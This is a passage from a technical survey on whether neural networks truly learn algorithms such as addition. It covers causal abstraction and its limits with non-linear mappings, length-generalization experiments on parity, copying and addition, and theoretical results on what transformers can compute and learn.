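The choice between algorithms that fit matters more when they would give different answers to untested problems. Suppose a network has answered every two-digit sum correctly, and researchers have found a state that seems to hold the carry into the tens column. They run 45 + 54, where the units produce no carry, and replace that state with the one from 36 + 59, where they do. If the network uses the school method, the tens column now adds up to 10, so it writes 0 and passes on a carry, and the answer changes from 99 to 109. If the network uses the two-column adder, the answer would be 009, because it works out the hundreds digit separately from the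 original columns, which produce no carry into the hundreds. The swap can therefore distinguish two procedures that give the same answer to every two-digit sum.

But an adder that checks as many columns to the right as it needs would also give 009. That adder can add numbers of any length, whereas the two-column adder fails on 5555 + 4445. Swaps between two-digit sums can't distinguish the two adders, because there are never more than two columns to check.

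### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The result also depends on which mappings researchers allow. Rotating the space of activities is a simple, linear operation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers allow any reversible mapping, however complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task.

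The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, and every possible output must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable for real networks, though some can fail.

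The assumptions about states suggest why the theorem holds. If every input produces a different state, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the state and replace that state with one that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires after a swap. The fit comes from the mapping, so it is little evidence of how the network normally works. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting.

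"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the same outputs as the network for the inputs in question. The theorem doesn't cover fitting a subtraction algorithm to a network that adds.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, because some of the networks couldn't do the task at all. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched. One algorithm for this compares the items in each pair, then compares the two results. In a small network with random, untrained weights, the most complicated mappings reached a swap accuracy of over 80% for that algorithm. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the answer is always yes or no.

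In another task, a language model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and has to complete a sentence like "Kristi gave it to" with the other person's name. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters, only those with 160 million or more learned the task. But with non-linear mappings, an algorithm that solves the task fitted untrained models of every size perfectly.

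A researcher who allowed such mappings could therefore find a sound algorithm in a network that gives wrong answers. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports a claim about a capability by identifying the algorithm behind that capability.

### Restricting the mappings and testing predictions

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, a complicated non-linear mapping fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear mappings followed the model's performance much more closely, as one would expect if they were detecting something the model had learned.

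Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear mappings. In some cases a linear mapping scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the mapping may have supplied part of the solution. Considering only linear mappings could also hide real mechanisms, because some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation serves as one of an algorithm's variables.

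Another reply is to require that the mapping work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear mapping using one set of names and tested it on another, its swap accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples or that a mapping fitted to those examples will work on others.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses internal variables to predict whether language models will answer correctly. One method checks whether the key variables of an algorithm are present in the model when it processes a question. Another bases its prediction on the values of those variables. On questions unlike those used to develop the methods, both outperformed methods that relied on internal features chosen without regard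 to their causal role. Capability claims need this kind of evidence, although it shows only that some answers are more likely to be wrong than others.

Geiger, Harding and Icard defend causal abstraction without denying the theorem. They compare the theorem to arguments by Putnam and the philosopher John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, the claim that a physical system runs a program is trivial. Many philosophers responded by tightening the definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm for which a suitable mapping exists, however contrived, because an experimenter can use the mapping to work out how to change the network to produce every effect the algorithm predicts. But they think a true claim about implementation may explain very little. In their view, a good explanation of a competence should help us predict what the system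 will do in new circumstances.

They illustrate this with a child who can tell when a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are either both matched or both mismatched. If she uses a general algorithm for comparing pairs, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If she failed, we would conclude that the original test had not measured a general ability to compare pairs.

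This defence of the definition is reasonable, but it makes "the network runs algorithm A" a much weaker premise. On this account, a network that has answered all two-digit sums correctly could, for those sums, implement both the two-column adder and a correct adder. To refute the claim that the network can add four-digit numbers, researchers need evidence that the first algorithm, rather than the second, describes what it does with longer numbers.

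Evidence of several kinds may help. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues recommend explanations at several levels, much like Marr's, so that findings at one level limit the possibilities at another. For example, a theory of addition implies that a carry may have to travel the whole length of the number. After finding a state that holds a carry, researchers who know this would also check how far away the carry can start.

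### What a refutation needs

Researchers can sometimes settle a capability claim without identifying the network's exact algorithm. Suppose several algorithms fit the findings, and the network uses one of them. If every one of them gives a wrong total somewhere in the range the claim covers, the claim is false. Quirke and Barez's one-layer network is an example, because both published accounts of it give a wrong total for 555 + 446. If all the algorithms give the right total throughout the range, the claim is true. If only some do, the findings don't show whether the claim is true.

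If any mapping between a network and an algorithm were allowed, we could never settle which procedure a network followed when it had passed all its tests. Its results would fit a correct adder and also countless faulty procedures like quus. Choosing one of these procedures would neither establish nor refute the claim that the network can add.

Some findings avoid the problem because they don't depend on interpreting states as variables. The engineer who opened the two-column adder only needed to know which columns could affect each digit. In a transformer, attention can in principle use information from any earlier token, so researchers would have to show from the weights that a distant column never affects a given digit.

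Predicted errors are also easier to trust, because anyone can check them by giving the network the sums. Suppose a network gets 99.1% of random four-digit sums right, as the two-column adder does, and researchers who have examined it name ten sums they expect it to get wrong. If it fails all ten, chance is a very poor explanation, because the probability of it failing ten random sums in a row is about 0.009¹⁰, or less than one in 10²⁰. Ten correct predictions of right answers would be much weaker evidence, because the network would get ten random sums in a row right about 91% of the time.

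If the researchers' ten sums all involve long carries, the comparison with random sums makes their account of the mechanism look better supported than it is, because many faulty adders get long carries wrong. A better test would include sums that the network should get right if rival accounts are correct. But even if the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, each wrong total is evidence against the capability claim. Quirke and Barez's prediction about sums such as 445 + 555 passed a check of this kind, which also gives some reason to trust what their analysis implies about sums that nobody has run.

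## Experiments on arithmetic and algorithmic tasks with longer inputs

People who say that a network can add usually mean that it can also add numbers longer than those in its training data. Researchers test this part of the claim by training a network on short inputs and then giving it inputs longer than any it was trained on. If it still answers correctly, they call this length generalization. Addition is the most popular task for these experiments, but researchers also use simpler ones, such as copying a list of words.

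### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, researchers train a network on random problems up to a maximum length, such as 20 digits, and then fix its weights. They test it on new problems of the same lengths, to check that it has learned the task at all, and on longer problems that follow the same rule and use the same symbols and format. An answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right, so a 40-digit total with one wrong digit scores zero.

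Longer problems are harder even for a network whose procedure never changes, because each extra digit is another chance for error. If the network writes each digit correctly 99.9% of the time, it will get about 99% of ten-digit answers right but only 90% of hundred-digit answers. The two-column adder also gets a larger share of longer sums wrong while following the same rule. So when judging whether a network's procedure has changed, it matters whether accuracy declines slowly or collapses just past the training length.

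Making numbers longer also always changes other features of the task. It puts digits in positions that the network has never had to process, moves matching digits further apart and allows longer chains of carries.

### Odd or even

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied parity in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*. Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. The string 01101 has three, so its parity is odd. A person can read such a string from left to right, remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

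The researchers took four versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, and trained them further on strings of 10 to 21 bits. The models handled these lengths almost perfectly but did badly on longer strings of up to 40 bits, and model size made little difference. The same happened with short computer programs that set variables to True or False. Models trained on programs with 3 to 8 steps rapidly lost accuracy as the test programs grew to 19 steps.

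In another experiment, every string had 30 bits and only the number of 1s varied. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was always right within that range. Outside it, the model did no better than guessing, even though the strings were the same length. Anil and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to count all the 1s at once and then apply a separate answer for each count. If so, it would have no answer for counts that were not in its training data.

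Models trained to solve the parity task with a chain of thought, or scratchpad, also failed on strings longer than those in training, even though each step is simple. Even their first few steps on these strings were often wrong. Padding the problems with dummy symbols, so that short and long ones took up the same space, helped only partly. A large model did much better when its prompt included a few worked examples with all the steps, and larger models had an advantage in this setting.

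### Telling the network where each digit is

Many researchers suspected that the position encoding was at fault. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) compared four common encodings with no encoding. A network without an encoding can still infer the order of the tokens, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if the first token contributes 1 and every other token contributes 0, the average at the tenth token is 1/10.

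The researchers trained separate networks, each with about 107 million parameters, on ten tasks, including copying and reversing a list of words, sorting numbers, parity and addition. For most tasks, the training inputs had lengths of up to 20 and the test inputs up to 40. Most networks were perfect or nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on. On longer inputs, the networks with no position encoding ranked best overall, while those with rotary encoding, which is popular in large language models, did poorly. A scratchpad helped only in some cases, and its format made a large difference.

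Other experiments have not reproduced this ranking. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) found that an absolute encoding, which gives every position its own label, worked better than no encoding. The paper points out that the networks with absolute encoding in the 2023 study were never trained on the labels for later positions, so their test inputs contained unfamiliar labels as well as being longer. In the 2024 experiments, every label appeared during training.

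The two studies also seem to disagree about copying. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported good results for networks without a position encoding, while the later paper found copying hard even with an absolute position encoding. But copying can be a different problem when words repeat. If no word in a list occurs twice, a network can find the word it has just written and copy the one after it. In "the cat saw the dog", this method fails after "the", because two different words follow it.

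For addition, researchers also changed how they wrote the numbers. One method reverses the digits, so that 147 + 255 = 402 becomes 741 + 552 = 204. The network then writes the units digit first, and each later digit depends only on one pair of digits and the previous carry. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced another method, which adds a letter to each digit to mark its column. In this notation, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, and the network can find the digits it needs by matching letters. Another group put random spaces between the digits, which got networks from 10 digits to 11 but no further.

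Position coupling offers similar help through the encoding itself by giving the same position label to symbols that belong together, such as digits in the same column of an addition problem. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) applied a version of this idea to parity with a scratchpad, training on strings of 10 to 40 bits. Replacing it with either of two more ordinary approaches made results on longer strings significantly worse.

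### The same recipe with different results

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined several of these methods. They reversed the digits, marked the columns with letters and used FIRE, a position encoding with a learned relation between distance and attention. During training, they also drew position labels at random from a wide range, so that longer inputs would not contain labels the networks hadn't seen. They trained ten networks, each with 25 million parameters, on 30 million sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. The best network got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. If its errors on different digits were independent, that would be about one wrong digit in 5,000.

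According to the paper, earlier methods had reached at most 1.5 times the training length, compared with 2.5 times in its own experiments. But the result depended heavily on how long the training sums were.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers the network could handle |
|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

Accuracy on longer numbers also depended on chance. The ten networks differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect up to 40 digits, but their accuracy varied widely on longer numbers, so tests of up to 40 digits could not have shown which networks added long numbers well. The analysis of 100-digit errors left out two networks because they got almost nothing right. Changing the order of the training examples could also make a large difference. During training, accuracy on long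 sums could rise and fall while accuracy on short ones stayed near perfect.

Larger networks were not reliably better. With FIRE, a network with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums after training on up to 40 digits, and did better than one with 268 million parameters.

Zhou and colleagues found errors about equally often with and without carries, whereas the two-column adder goes wrong only when it misses a carry. Excluding the two networks with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the errors with FIRE were mistakes in a single digit, spread fairly evenly along the number. Networks with other encodings often ended their answers too early. When networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits made mistakes on 11-digit sums, they had often added a neighboring digit instead of the correct one, which suggests that they had more trouble finding the right digits than adding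 them.

### Running the same layers again

An ordinary transformer applies the same number of layers to a short sum as to a long one. A looped transformer passes its internal state through one block of layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation on longer inputs without more parameters. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60.

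Three of the four tasks in the experiments were adding binary numbers, copying, and giving the different symbols in a list in order of first appearance, so that a, b, a, c, b becomes a, b, c. The fourth, Dyck-1, comes from the study of formal languages and tests how well a network handles nested structure, such as brackets within brackets.

The researchers also varied how many times the block ran during training. In three versions, it ran 20 times for every input, once for each symbol or digit, or a random number of times within five of that count. In a fourth, the network learned when to stop. For the paper's main figures, the researchers used the correct answer to choose the best number of loops for each problem, which isn't possible in ordinary use. The table instead gives average accuracy when each method set its own number of loops.

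| Task | 20 loops | Loops equal to length | Within five of length | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 18% | 14% | 30% | 39% |
| Dyck-1 | 52% | 34% | 85% | 93% |
| Listing different symbols | 24% | 65% | 69% | 78% |
| Copying | 33% | 44% | 54% | 41% |

Even the best method got well under half of the longer binary sums right. Ordinary transformers with 3 or 60 layers did well on the training lengths, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer inputs.

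As in the earlier experiments on addition, networks with similar accuracy on short inputs could differ greatly on long ones. Learned stopping made results more consistent between runs. On Dyck-1, using the best number of loops for each problem, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points with loops equal to length and under 4 with learned stopping. In copying, learned stopping also gave the most consistent results, but their average was lower than with random variation in the number of loops.

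### Every two-digit sum and almost no three-digit ones

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) examines a much smaller extension, from two digits to three. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) Shintani trained a tiny one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry that the column method needs.

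The network got 92% of these sums right. Shintani then wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, so that 49 + 07 = 056 became 049 + 007 = 0056. Accuracy fell to 0.08%. The numbers and carries were the same, so the change of layout alone made the network fail. On real three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it got 0.02% right.

Shintani also tried simplified versions of position coupling and Abacus embeddings, another arithmetic encoding, which marks each digit's place in its number. With either one, the network got at most 0.3% of the longer sums right. This is weak evidence about the original methods, because the test used a very small network and no training examples in the longer layout.

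Shintani then tried to correct the failure by adding different kinds of training examples:

1. Adding the two-digit sums in the three-digit layout raised accuracy on that layout to 44%, but the network still got no three-digit sums right when there was no carry into the hundreds.
2. In the training data, the hundreds digit of the answer had only ever shown whether there was a carry, so it was always 0 or 1. The network tended to use it in the same way for three-digit sums. Examples aimed at this problem brought the first two digits of the answer right in 31% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of carry, but no more than 5% of complete answers were correct.
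3. Examples that taught the last digits together with the correct first digits raised complete accuracy to between 54% and 70%. A comparison network that received the same amount of other data reached 31% to 42%.
4. In a larger network with two layers, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit. Examples aimed at those errors raised accuracy on the hardest group of sums from 66% to 82%.

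Shintani had changed the training data, so the later scores don't measure how well a network can extend what it learned from two-digit sums. But the original near-zero score had several causes, and correcting one of them often left the complete answer wrong.

### Learners that made no errors

Some systems other than transformers have handled much longer numbers. An early one was the Neural GPU, which Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced in 2016. According to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025), the best versions trained on binary numbers with up to 20 digits and could then add or multiply random numbers with 2,000 digits. But few training runs produced such a network, and in later tests all the trained networks failed on certain regular patterns only a few digits long.

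Papazov and colleagues built a learner that moves around a grid. At each step it reads a symbol, writes one and moves by at most one square. It trained on complete records of what an expert program wrote and where it moved. After training on 225 records of decimal addition with numbers of up to three digits, it made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,450 digits. For decimal multiplication, it trained on 10,000 records with numbers of up to five digits and made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 180 digits. Longer numbers needed more memory than the researchers' processor had.

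These tests were small. For each length, they used ten random pairs of numbers and 100 pairs in which each number repeated a single digit, a pattern that had been hard for the Neural GPU. A learner that got one random sum in ten wrong on average would still have about a 35% chance of getting all ten random sums right.

The researchers add that no general procedure can tell from the descriptions of any two such machines whether they always behave alike. This follows from a well-known result about computer programs. The result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular learner, but the researchers relied on tests.

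Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, went further with another neural cellular automaton, a type of network Wei also trained to multiply. After training on inputs of length 16, the network solved every parity and binary addition test at lengths of up to a million, although the longest parity test used only one string.

The addition tests included 111…1 + 1, where one carry has to travel the whole length of the number. With a million digits, this took the automaton 1,000,001 steps, while a random sum of the same length took 22. The carry rule has only eight cases, because each column has two bits and may or may not receive a carry. As with multiplication, the network trained on the correct next state at each step, not just on finished sums.

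### Long sums and unfamiliar digits in large language models

Researchers who test a large language model usually can't choose the maximum length of the numbers it trains on, because its training text contains numbers of many lengths. They can still measure how its accuracy changes as numbers get longer. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on adding numbers of up to 20 digits. The standard prompt asked the models to think step by step before answering. The results describe an older generation of models.

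Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, got 99.6% of two-digit sums right, 79% of ten-digit sums and 58% of twenty-digit sums. With a constant error rate per digit, 79% at ten digits would imply about 63% at twenty, not far from the actual 58%. Yan and colleagues report that many models did worse on sums of four to six digits and then improved at eight to ten, which they take as evidence against a single rule. Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5-7B don't show that recovery. Its accuracy fell until nine digits, stayed close to 79% until thirteen, and then mostly fell again.

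The researchers also swapped the two numbers, since A + B always equals B + A. At the most predictable setting, Llama 3.1 8B got only one order right for about 27% of 50,000 pairs. Any adder that makes mistakes will sometimes do this. The model's overall accuracy was 43%, so if its errors in the two orders had been independent, it would have got exactly one order right for about half of the pairs. The swaps therefore add little to what the overall error rate already shows.

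One test replaced the ten digits with other symbols. In one version, u stood for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 became dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt included a table for adding any two symbols, an explanation of how to carry, and two worked examples. Every model tested with both digits and symbols was less accurate with symbols.

| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
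| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The paper's abstract gives 7.5% as the highest accuracy with symbols, but its tables contain several higher scores. Models trained to reason at length tended to do better than other models with the new symbols. They had no consistent advantage with ordinary digits, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4%, slightly below DeepSeek-V3.

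Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns instead of following an abstract rule. But the test also changes how the model receives the problem. The tokenizer may split a string such as "dcce" into tokens that don't correspond to single digits, and the model has to keep using a table it has only just seen. The results don't distinguish these difficulties from the lack of a general procedure for adding.

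Explaining the ordinary rules didn't help either. When the prompt described column addition and included worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries fell from 74% to between 38% and 55%, with another language model grading the steps. Further training on ordinary sums raised the model's accuracy with digits from 83% to 97%, but it solved none of the symbol problems. Training on the symbol problems raised accuracy on them to 31%, but the model then got none of the ordinary sums right.

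## What transformers can compute at every input length, according to theory

Many trained networks fail on longer inputs, and theorists have tried to work out whether these failures are unavoidable. Their results address three questions: whether any setting of a transformer's weights would add numbers of every length, whether training finds such a setting, and whether training on short examples is enough. An answer to one doesn't settle the others. For example, a proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that any trained network has them.

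### A fixed number of layers

A transformer with a fixed number of layers and no chain of thought can do many computations in parallel but only a few steps in sequence. Theorists compare such transformers to a class of circuits called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines this class as allowing a different circuit for each input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1, and each gate can take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow as fast as some fixed power of the input length, but the number of layers has a fixed limit. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

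This limit doesn't rule out addition, because a circuit can work out all the carries at the same time instead of one after another. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to 9. For two fifty-digit numbers, there are 1,275 ways to pair a place that might receive a carry with a column to its right, and the circuit can check them all at once. Hundred-digit numbers have 5,050 such pairs, but the circuit needs no extra layers.

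Other problems seem to need more steps in sequence, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of connected points. *Let Me Think!* treats the TC⁰ limit as evidence that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this directly for maps of every size. The evidence depends on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory.

A chain of thought lets a transformer take more steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* lists the results in the table for inputs of length n. These results assume slightly different idealisations of attention and precision.

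| Length of the chain of thought | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| about log n tokens | only problems in TC⁰ |
| in proportion to n | everything computable in time proportional to n, and nothing that needs more than about n² |
| up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems solvable in time up to a fixed power of n |
| unlimited | anything a computer can compute |

The addition method taught in school takes time proportional to the length of the numbers, so there are weights with which an idealised transformer can add numbers of any length by writing out its steps. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes the related result that a chain of thought lets a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

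Running the same layers repeatedly also gives a transformer extra steps. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) gives solutions to copying, parity and addition that repeat one simple procedure as many times as the input requires. In its experiments, looped networks that learned to vary the number of steps did better on longer inputs than the alternatives.

### Weights for parity that training rarely finds

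Weights that solve a task can exist but be hard to find through training. One example is parity, the task of telling whether a count is odd or even. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have constructed transformers that compute parity, but that it is hard for transformers to learn.

An idealised transformer could compute whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s (its parity) in two steps, if each token is labelled with its position as a fraction of the string's length and with whether that position is odd or even. For the string 01101, the network first averages the bits and gets 3/5. It then attends to the token labelled 3/5 and copies its other label, "odd". An extra starting token, labelled 0 and "even", handles strings with no 1s. The same weights work at every length, provided that attention can spread evenly over the bits in one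 layer and pick out exactly one token in the next. If attention could only pick out single tokens, no weights would compute parity at every length.

The solution becomes more fragile as strings get longer. In a string of 1,000 bits, 500 ones give an average of 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501, but the correct answers are opposite. A slight change to the weights could make the network attend to the neighbouring token and get the answer wrong.

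A function is sensitive if small changes to its input often change its output. Parity is as sensitive as possible because flipping any bit changes the answer. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved that transformers that fit sensitive functions must sit in very steep minima, where some small changes to the weights sharply increase the error. In their experiments, the minima for parity became steeper as the training strings got longer. Steepness hardly changed for the task of deciding which of two symbols is more common, where flipping one bit rarely changes the answer.

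*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), in discussing this work, points out that such solutions also occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights. Hahn and Rofin argue that the steepness explains why transformers are hard to train on parity and why those that do learn it tend to fail on longer strings. The difficulty depends on the architecture as well as the task. Recurrent networks, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running state, learn parity easily and also handle longer strings.

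### Programs for copying and adding

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict which learned tasks transformers will also perform on longer inputs. They built on RASP, a programming language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Some operations change each token separately, as the MLP does, and others gather information from tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. A program is a fixed list of these operations without loops, and each operation needs at most one transformer layer.

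Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that they thought a transformer would struggle to learn. A program may compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it may not do other arithmetic with positions, such as halving the length of the input to find the middle. A network that learned to find the middle of inputs of 20 tokens would probably have to learn it again for inputs of 50.

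The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer that has fully learned its training data is likely to generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can solve the task at every length.
2. It can do so with a simple RASP-L program.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but goes wrong elsewhere.

The third condition is meant to exclude functions like quus. If the training sums contain only short chains of carries, a program that ignores long chains may be shorter than a correct one and fit the data equally well.

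Copying a list in which no word occurs twice takes one line of RASP-L, because the program only has to look in the original list for the last word it wrote and output the word after it. If words can repeat, the program has to go by position instead. To write the seventh word of the copy, it must find the seventh word of the original, which requires arithmetic on positions that RASP-L forbids.

The school method of addition breaks several of RASP-L's rules. Written as an ordinary program, it halves the input length to find where the second number starts, then loops through the columns from right to left and looks up each pair of digits by position. RASP-L has no loops and doesn't allow these calculations with positions.

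Addition does have a RASP-L program if letters mark the columns and the answer starts with the units. To decide whether a column receives a carry, the program checks only the previous column, which passes on a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, or if they sum to 9 and the digit written below them is 0. In 5555 + 4445, the units sum to 10, so the program writes 0 and carries 1. The tens sum to 9, and the carry makes the written digit 0. When the program reaches the hundreds, the 9 and the written 0 show that the tens received a carry and passed it on. The program can carry across any number of columns while looking back only one, because each written digit reflects whether its column received a carry.

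A RASP-L program can also write the answer in the usual order, but it is much longer because it has to find where every chain of carries ends. In line with this, trained networks given column letters could do longer random sums in either order, but could do sums with the longest possible carries only in the reversed order. They could do those in the usual order too once the training data included carry chains of many lengths, as the third condition would suggest.

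The conjecture also helps predict when writing out steps will help. For parity, keeping a running record of "odd" or "even" breaks a long calculation into single steps. For finding the most common symbol in a list, the steps that Zhou and colleagues tried required a more complicated program than computing the answer directly, and the networks did worse with them.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program, so a program's existence isn't evidence about how a particular network works. They also can't predict how far a network will generalise. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that a short program for a task may exist without being easy to learn, because a large transformer with random starting weights tends to mix many computations chaotically.

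### Eliminating the wrong algorithms

Because RASP-L was not fully formal, it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner considers transformers with a context window of n tokens that give the right output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. Among these, it chooses one with a close to minimal penalty, which rises with the number of layers and attention heads, the precision, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions.

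The theorem applies to functions that a "limit transformer" can compute. A limit transformer is a mathematical object with an infinite context window that can use positions only to pick out nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every third token. If it can compute a function, then beyond some value of n, every transformer the learner chooses will compute that function correctly on inputs up to the full length of its window, which is twice the training length.

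The proof works by elimination. The penalty leaves only a finite number of algorithms, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. If there are three wrong algorithms and they first fail at lengths 9, 30 and 200, only correct ones remain once the training inputs go up to length 200. The proof requires the list to be finite. An adder that checks only 30 columns to the right for carries first fails on 31-digit numbers, and one that checks 1,000 columns first fails on 1,001-digit numbers. If the learner had to consider every adder of this kind, no training length would eliminate all the wrong ones.

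The researchers used another restricted language, C-RASP, to find out which functions the theorem covers. Its programs count how many earlier tokens meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. A program can check that brackets balance, for instance, by counting opening and closing brackets, but no C-RASP program can compute parity.

A separate proof shows that no limit transformer of the required kind can add numbers of every length in ordinary notation. Suppose Alice has the first half of an input and Bob has the second. For any such transformer, Alice can send Bob all he needs to finish the calculation in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of bits. But if the two halves are the numbers to be added, Bob needs every digit of Alice's number to work out the total. Doubling the length of her number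 doubles the bits needed to send it, so for long enough numbers the message is too short. The same problem arises in copying arbitrary strings.

This is compatible with the circuits that add in parallel, because TC⁰ allows a different circuit for each length. But it means the idealised learner would need more layers, larger weights or higher precision as the numbers got longer.

To test the theory, the researchers trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and measured their accuracy on lengths up to 150. They used results up to length 100 to choose the training settings, so the fairest test is on lengths from 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple formal languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised only on the 13 with programs. One of the other four looks trivial to a person, since it only requires deciding whether the last letter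 other than e in a string of a's, b's and e's is b. Results on eight other tasks, including copying with and without repeated symbols, also matched the theory.

All the tasks in these tests belong to TC⁰, so no one could have used the older limit to predict which ones transformers would succeed on. But the theorem assumes that the learner fits every short input perfectly, and *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) still describes the guarantees as holding under an idealised learning model. The theorem also doesn't explain why networks with the same training but different starting weights can differ so much on long sums.

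### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is enough without giving it. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first figures. For one-layer limit transformers with finite precision, they proved that if two of them agree to within an error of ε on every input up to length N, they agree to within a fixed multiple of ε on inputs of any length. A sufficient N is

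N = O(max{2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε²})

The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The precision is p bits, and γ is the smallest gap between the highest attention score a token can give and any lower one. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the number of positions after which the position labels repeat, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the network can use exact distances.

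Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the second term by 64, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and about 4.3 billion for a gap of 0.5. These lengths are sufficient, but much shorter ones may also be enough.

The proof shows that for every long input there is a short one on which each of the two transformers produces nearly the same output. Suppose their outputs depend only on the proportion of a's. A string of a million symbols with 300,000 a's then produces the same outputs as a string of ten symbols with three. If the two transformers match on all short strings, they must also match on the long one. This substitution doesn't work for parity, because 300,000 is even and 3 is odd.

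If we know that a network belongs to a sufficiently restricted class, a finite set of correct answers can therefore determine the rest of the function it computes, at least approximately. Showing that a trained network belongs to such a class would require measuring its weights, precision and attention scores, so we would need evidence about mechanism to extend the test results to longer inputs.

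In experiments with small transformers, the error on longer inputs levelled off, and it did so at a lower level when the training inputs were longer. Izzo and colleagues also derived a bound for two-layer networks with infinite precision, but the problem remains open for deeper networks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) says that the C-RASP framework is, to the researchers' knowledge, the most predictive account. It also reports a proof that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program. Sufficient lengths can be calculated for a finite-precision version, but the bounds are exponential.

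### "Every length" in a finite network

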